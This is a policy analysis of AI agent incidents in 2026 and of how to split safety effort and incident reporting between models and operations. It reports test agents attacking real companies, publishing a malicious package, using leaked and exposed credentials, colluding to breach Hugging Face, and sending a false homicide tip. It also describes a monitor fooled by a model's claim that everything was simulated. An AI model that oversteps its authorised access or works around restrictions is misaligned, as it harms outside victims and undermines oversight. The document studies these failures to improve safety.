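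Three models reached real systems. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it realised the company was real. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional one. In all four runs, it recognised that the systems were real and continued attacking them.

Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was not real, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

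In July, Anthropic judged all this to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. The company reasoned, sensibly on its face, that Claude treated whatever it found as part of the exercise because the company had given it false information and ordered it to attack something.

Anthropic tested that reasoning in the September assessment. It edited what the model had just seen in the recording of the Mythos 5 run, then reran the model from that point many times. This is close to running the test of cause as an experiment. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, strong evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

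When the model was about to commit to its plan, the added evidence raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in roughly 45% of runs with or without that evidence. Only a blunt statement that a particular machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

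Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run, without its context. The copies labelled 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions during the run. The model could understand the evidence, but Anthropic described its reasoning about that evidence as "biased". The company also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

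These experiments have weaknesses. The edited runs began partway through a recording in which the model might already have been misbehaving. Other AI models graded most of the results, and simulated tool responses can differ from real ones. These problems distort the absolute rates more than the differences between conditions, and the conclusion depends mainly on the differences. The conclusion is also more credible than the July explanation because it was unfavorable to the company's own product.

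Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. Better instructions might have been enough to stop Opus 4.7, because it attacked far less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model stopped partly by luck, since it usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points.

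#### An instruction that wore off

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one more step came after the reminder, and in 40% when three did. It never stopped in runs without a reminder.

TuSimple's truck obeyed an old command that should have expired, whereas the model here soon stopped following an instruction that was still valid. A time stamp would not help with that, but a permission setting would, because the connection would still be blocked three steps later.

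During long runs, software condenses the agent's history to free up space, and this can affect the agent's answers about risk. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 recording at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might, but the figure was close to zero by the time it published the package. It then rose to about 40% after the software condensed the history for the second time. An apparent change in the model's judgment may therefore depend partly on which details the software kept.

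#### Months without an alarm

Anthropic began searching its recordings on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own agents. It found the three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which turned up in August. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

The recordings contained the evidence, but nobody was watching the tests as they ran. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that monitors tests in progress. If an agent tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A launch halt might have saved Amazon's second drone in Tolleson in a similar way.

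A safeguard of this kind can share a weakness with the model it monitors. Another of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads an agent's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated as true the model's written claim that everything was simulated.

### Twelve hundred agents that were supposed to be alone

The OpenAI break-in was larger and fits the operational explanation less well. On 8 July 2026, the company launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill, each in its own closed environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI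 models and data.

Several things had gone wrong before any agent misbehaved. The agents shared a store of software packages that was not designed to keep users apart, which let them notice one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents given those tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. The agents also expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained their answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

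None of this forced the agents to attack anyone. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. One agent, quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, so it was possible for an agent to make the right judgement.

Isolation also failed for different reasons in the two companies' tests. Claude went through a connection that people had left open by mistake. Anthropic noted in July that OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

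No vehicle in the earlier cases searched for a way around its own safeguards. Reason's Swiss cheese model is less reassuring for an AI agent that does, because the model assumes that an accident needs the holes in several layers to line up by chance. Suppose a system has four independent layers, and each lets one attempt in 100 through. A single random error passes all four about once in 100 million times. But if an agent can try each layer 100 times, keeps its progress and faces no penalty for failed attempts, it has a 63% chance of getting through any one layer and about a 16% chance of getting through all four. Locking the agent out after a few failed attempts would restore much of the lost protection.

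The number of agents also mattered. Baidu's cars in Wuhan probably stopped together because they all depended on the same central system. OpenAI's agents all depended on a single package store, but they also recruited one another. One agent sent about a tenth of assignments on the message board during its active periods. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to that agent.

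METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read roughly 1,300 very long recordings, and missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident and could not explain why many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July.

### A false tip about a murder

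Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a milder set of cases, in which models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, sent a sensitive form, or reached data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

In the best-known case, a test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. It left the contact details blank and submitted the form.

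Anthropic's instructions had banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A list of forbidden actions omits whatever its writer didn't foresee, which is a serious weakness when the pages are random. Letting the agent read pages but send nothing would have prevented the tip, though it would have made the test less realistic.

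A model with good judgement would not have needed the rule. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and did not mean to mislead anyone. If so, Claude would have misread the situation rather than pursued a goal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company uses the term "persistence" for most of the other cases, meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task. In one such case, Mythos 5 took an access token that a state agency had left exposed on its public dashboard and used it to query a database without permission and without paying the fee.

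The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in October. The only safeguard that worked was the victim's own spam filtering. The website had marked the message as spam and never passed it on, so detectives lost no time on it.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not disclose how many incidents it had found, how many recordings it had reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared.

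A controlled test outside Anthropic gives a rough rate for such failures. The security firm Aikido built a simulated gym whose booking system had weak checks and gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 access to it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, the agent got past the limit on how early it could book in nine of ten runs. In two runs it also cancelled another customer's reservation. Ten runs is a small sample, and a security firm has a commercial interest in such findings. Still, the test shows how the two kinds of failure can combine. The agent cancelled a reservation to get a place, and it could do so only because the gym's server never checked whether it was allowed to.

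### The two questions applied

| Incident | Better judgement by the model | Better instructions, permissions or software | Time before the company found it or began to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's serving faults, 2025 | No effect | Would have prevented it | Four weeks |
| Claude break-ins, 2026 | Would have prevented them | Would have prevented them | About three months for the earliest of the first three, seven for the fourth |
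| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, 2026 | Would have prevented it | Would probably have prevented it | Outside METR's investigation |
| False tip in Philadelphia, 2026 | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it | 72 days |

Among the agent incidents, only the serving faults had nothing to do with the model's judgement. Such cases make up a larger share of the vehicle record, including Pony.ai, TuSimple, Pendleton and Orlando. The difference may be real, since the model in an agent makes more of the decisions. It may also reflect what companies choose to publish. Few people would write a report about a wrong setting that kept an agent from finishing its work, whereas a model that breaks into a company makes the news.

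### Frameworks and counts

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes three categories of causes for agent incidents. System factors are choices made in design and development, such as poor filtering of input. Contextual factors are features of the situation, such as the tools available or a web page containing malicious text. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to understand information or make good decisions. In this framework, cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of an incident but result from the other two kinds of factors, much as Reason traces slips by staff back to latent conditions.

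The scheme suits the Mythos 5 break-in because an investigator can record the open connection, the misleading instructions and the misread evidence without having to choose between them. It is less useful for separating operational failures from model failures. Training is a development choice, so recklessness learned in training and a badly written input filter would both count as system factors. According to the framework's text, the line between system and contextual factors can also blur.

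Public databases are not enough to establish the proportions either. By August 2026 the AI Incident Database had numbered more than 1,630 incidents, including agent break-ins, chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm, and a leak of users' conversations. Two of the Claude break-ins came from one disclosure but have separate entries, each with 16 press reports. The labels can also go out of date. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. Eight days later, Anthropic no longer thought that explanation was enough.

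*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, cited earlier on rollback, has a better-defined sample. But its incidents are failures of the services that run models, so they resemble the serving faults and not the break-ins.

Anthropic's July review is unusual in giving the total number of runs as well as the number with break-ins. Claude might have had internet access in 141,006 runs, and six of them involved break-ins, or about one in 23,500. That rate is reassuring only if most of those runs gave Claude a comparable incentive to break in, and Anthropic has not published how many did. OpenAI's incident shows how much the choice of denominator matters. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, but they were at most a few per cent of all the agents launched. The 58% figure is more relevant to anyone about to let agents communicate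 freely, and the lower figure to anyone who is sure their agents can't.

Agents have a major advantage for investigators because a recording can preserve each step and much of the model's written reasoning, and engineers can change one detail and run the model again, which nobody could do with the truck near Tucson. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. Anthropic looked for such a cause in its training of Mythos 5 and did not find a single one.

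Outsiders depend on the companies for all of this material. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its recordings and staff for an investigation of the four incidents. But Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, complained that the company had not answered when asked how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. One reader of METR's report called on LessWrong for "NTSB-level access" to such incidents, required by law if necessary.

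## How to divide safety effort between the model and its operation

Either a better model or better operation would probably have prevented most of the AI agent incidents just compared, but a company with a limited budget still has to decide which to improve first.

The disagreement over priorities partly reflects a difference between fields. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, write that traditional safety engineers work on "downstream" safety, which means assessing a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. Researchers who work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, usually study "upstream" properties that don't depend on a particular use, such as whether a model can evade human control.

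### The case for more work on operations

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are repeating old mistakes. The researchers reviewed disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and concluded that people had known about the hazards beforehand but organisations had not acted on them. They see the same conditions in AI companies, including constant rush and hostility to bad news. Because they chose only cases that ended in disaster, their review can't show how often rushed companies avoid one.

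They also argue that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. Suppose an agent deletes files more than a year old, and a backup program restores lost files with their original dates. Both work as designed. But if the agent runs just after a restoration, it deletes the old files that the backup program has just recovered. Even a more capable model would have no reason to keep them unless someone had told it about the restoration.

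The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a model that nobody can misuse is about as achievable as a computer that nobody can use for bad things, according to a summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). After the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc (2023) published a harsher objection from a safety engineer's viewpoint, which described the summit's emphasis on frontier models as increasingly like "safety washing".

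Operational controls also work whatever the agent's reasons are. If a test computer has no internet connection, an agent can't use it to attack a real company, either by mistake or in a determined effort to finish its task. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA rely on this in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), whose title uses the administration's term for advanced AI. Their ten voluntary practices include giving agents only the access they need and restricting them to an approved list of network addresses. The agencies advise companies to expect that agents will often "locate and exploit misconfigurations".

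Engineers already have a method for finding hazards, called STPA, which is based on Leveson's theory of accidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applied STPA to a simple control system containing AI and identified ways of losing control of the system, but did not compare the method with alternatives.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes combining STPA with information flow control, which restricts where data can go. This would address a weakness in agent software, which often adds each tool's output to the text the model reads, so one output can influence every later step. For example, a label on text from a medical record could stop the agent from emailing that text to an outside address, even if the model generates a command to send it.

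Changing an organisation is harder than adding a label. Kroll and colleagues themselves warn that nobody can install a safety culture like an operating system. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect when colleagues treated the dissent as a formality. A company can therefore predict the benefit of an expiry limit more confidently than that of a new safety committee.

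### The case for keeping the weight on the model

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many proposed policies fail to address the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. One such reality is that agents sometimes look for ways around their own checks, which Pony.ai's cars would not do after engineers corrected their position check. A new version of an agent may find a gap that the previous version missed, so a safeguard can become less effective even if nobody changes it.

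*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats loss of control as a hazard that safety engineers can manage. It proposes that safeguards always match or exceed the deployed model's abilities. If they fall behind, the company must strengthen them or limit the model to what the existing safeguards can cover. Following this operational rule requires good measurements of the model's abilities, so even a company that puts most of its safety effort into operations has to study the model.

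The main reason to give the model priority is the risk of severe outcomes. Most of the vehicle accidents injured one person or nobody, while an attack by a large group of capable AI agents could harm many people at once. Kroll and colleagues, who oppose this view, say that Nick Bostrom, Dan Hendrycks and Eliezer Yudkowsky treat AI as so new that safety engineers must start from scratch. But a person can worry about extreme outcomes and still accept that interlocks are useful.

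Some risks that were hypothetical a few years ago have become real. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from hypothetical future inventions as a distraction from real systems, but that doesn't show the risks are small.

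For the same reason, past accidents are a poor guide to new abilities. A count of accidents made in 2024 would have included no attack by a group of agents on another company, and today's count may omit the next new kind of accident. System safety specialists reply that new technology often fails in old ways. For example, an ordinary security review could have found the weakness in the shared package store that let OpenAI's agents notice one another.

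Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent outages, so a grant for that purpose may only replace money they would have spent anyway. Kroll and colleagues would answer that business pressure often works against safety. They cite Boeing, which suppressed safety work on its 737 MAX even though crashes could ground the aircraft, as they later did for more than a year. Commercial incentives are weakest when the harm falls on outsiders. When stopped robotaxis delayed an ambulance in San Francisco, Waymo did not lose a customer. Companies have a similar commercial incentive to improve their models, since few people would pay for an agent that deletes their work.

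*A layman friendly summary of alignment research*, adapted from a note for the French administration, argues that safety receives a very small share of AI resources and that the leading companies' current methods are unsatisfactory. The small share is a reason to spend more on model research, but if current methods are unsatisfactory, the extra money may remove little risk unless it funds new ones.

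*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that choosing between them takes skill. This is sensible, but anyone setting a budget also needs a way to compare the measures.

### What an extra dollar prevents

A rough comparison uses this expression:

value of extra effort = probability of the failure × severity × fraction that the effort removes ÷ cost

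Suppose an AI developer can spend $2 million next year on one of two projects. The operations project would improve permissions and release checks to prevent incidents such as an agent deleting customers' data. The model project would train agents to stop when they meet a restriction, to prevent a severe attack. All the numbers are invented, and severity is the dollar value of the harm to everyone affected.

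| | Operations project, both sets | Model project, first set | Model project, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the failure in a year | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Severity | $20 million | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Fraction removed | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Cost | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Harm prevented per dollar | $2.00 | $0.50 | $5.00 |

The operations project is four times as valuable as the model project in the first set, but the model project is two and a half times as valuable in the second. The ranking reverses because the severity of the attack changed, which is the only difference between the sets, and it switches at a severity of $40 billion.

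Multiplying the attack's probability by ten would have had the same effect. A company can usually estimate its own costs fairly well, but informed people's estimates of the probability of a severe attack could differ by a factor of 100. This difference probably explains much of the dispute over priorities.

The two sets could also describe the same attack, one from the developer's position and the other from the public's. If the developer is worth $10 billion, it cannot lose more than that, even if the attack does $100 billion of damage. Spending on operations would then reduce the company's expected losses most, while spending on the model would do more to reduce the public's. A company can therefore make a sound business decision and still spend too little on preventing the worst outcomes.

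The projects also overlap, because tighter permissions would stop some attacks. If the operations project also removed 6% of the severe risk in the second set, it would prevent another $6 million of expected harm. It would then match the model project, at $5.00 of expected harm prevented per dollar spent. Controls that work against both kinds of failure are therefore good ones to fund first, even for someone who worries mainly about the model.

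The advantage of spending on operations shrinks as a company completes the easy repairs. In the example, the first $2 million reduces the expected harm from operations failures from $10 million a year to $6 million. If the next $2 million removes only 5% of the remaining harm, it prevents $0.15 of harm per dollar, and the model project becomes the better choice in both sets.

Kroll and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation when the probabilities are only assumptions. Organisations often multiply several supposedly small chances, get a tiny number and then ignore the risk. Using the expression to find out which input matters most is safer than using it to prove that a risk is negligible.

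### What companies have to report

In September 2026 the United States had no general requirement for companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by AI systems, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if nobody has been harmed.

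The federal position became stricter in October, when Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The Force's statement did not specify any penalties.

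California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover incident reporting by frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the "critical safety incidents" covered by California's SB 53. They include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, with a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

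| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, with a faster route for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| What the public can see | An anonymised state report, starting in 2027 | Individual reports exempt from the public records law |

The California deadline is from the National Law Review, and the plan for an anonymised report is from Johnson (2025). The 15 days start when a company discovers an incident, so the deadline gives it no reason to search for incidents more thoroughly. A shorter deadline would not have helped Anthropic notice sooner that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

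These thresholds are much higher than those for robotaxis. A robotaxi operator must report a crash that does a little over $1,000 of damage, but California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). After the break-in, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

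OpenAI notified the European Union's AI authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that EU law covered the break-in but may not cover future incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU rules also do not require an independent investigation.

The voluntary federal practices have a broader threshold, but a database built on their definition of a "control incident" would contain mostly model failures, as vehicle recalls do. The definition covers incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It would exclude the faults in Claude's serving software and an agent that deleted the wrong accounts because its instructions included an old list. The agencies also ask for reports of near misses,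 which could include an internet connection that staff found open before any agent had used it.

### Outside evaluation and current spending

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use outside evaluators. The federal practices recommend working with independent auditors but do not require it. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not made it public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre has also faced questions about its independence. Officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

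Outside investigations therefore depend largely on the companies' consent. METR has access to OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. These agreements produce useful evidence, but a company could refuse access after a more embarrassing incident.

Public figures on spending are too incomplete to show whether the current division is right. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists amounts for several philanthropic funders. Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and the total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of that year to $266 million by June 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. These amounts do not separate work on models from work on operations. No reliable public figure exists for what AI companies spend on either.

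### Choices for those who build, use, regulate and fund agents

A developer should start with controls that also contain a misbehaving model, such as cutting test computers off from the internet and watching runs as they happen. After that, it should probably spend most of its additional safety money on the model, because severe risks are concentrated there and a company using the agent usually cannot retrain it. Before using each more capable model, the developer should attack its own safeguards again and limit the model's access if they fail.

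A hospital or shop that uses another company's agent can remove almost none of the risk by working on the model, because its only option there is to switch suppliers. It should spend its money on narrow permissions, human approval for irreversible steps, and a tested way to return to the previous version. For example, a booking agent that can create appointments but not cancel them can't remove another patient's appointment. The contract should state who monitors the agent and who can stop it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which drew more than 400 participants, identified a continuing need to clarify how responsibilities are divided among developers, deployers and users.

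Regulators are most useful where a company's interests differ from the public's. GovAI recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. The report form should have separate questions on whether better judgement by the model would have prevented the harm and whether better operation would have, so that both causes are counted. Lower reporting thresholds will bring in many trivial reports, so regulators also need a severity scale to decide which to read first.

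It is easier to require companies to file an incident report than to make them report candidly. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a frank account of what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to other engineers. GovAI suggests trying a safe harbour that would give companies some legal protection for early, honest reports. The White House task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, but Emergent is a software vendor and its account needs confirmation. It would be reasonable to limit such protection to reduced penalties for what a company reports promptly, and to leave victims free to claim compensation.

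Rules for large developers also leave out agents that run on freely available models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The original developer may be unable to monitor or switch off copies of the model, so regulators would need reports from users and victims.

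A research funder should mostly leave outages to the companies that lose money from them. Grants are better spent on research into why agents work around restrictions and on investigators whom companies do not pay. Funders could also pay for trials that measure how much risk a safeguard removes, by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. Break-ins are too rare on ordinary tasks for this to work well. At the rate Anthropic found, one break-in per 23,500 runs, 10,000 runs without the safeguard would more likely than not produce none. Researchers would therefore need tasks that lead to break-ins more often than normal work does, and would then have to check whether the result holds for normal work.
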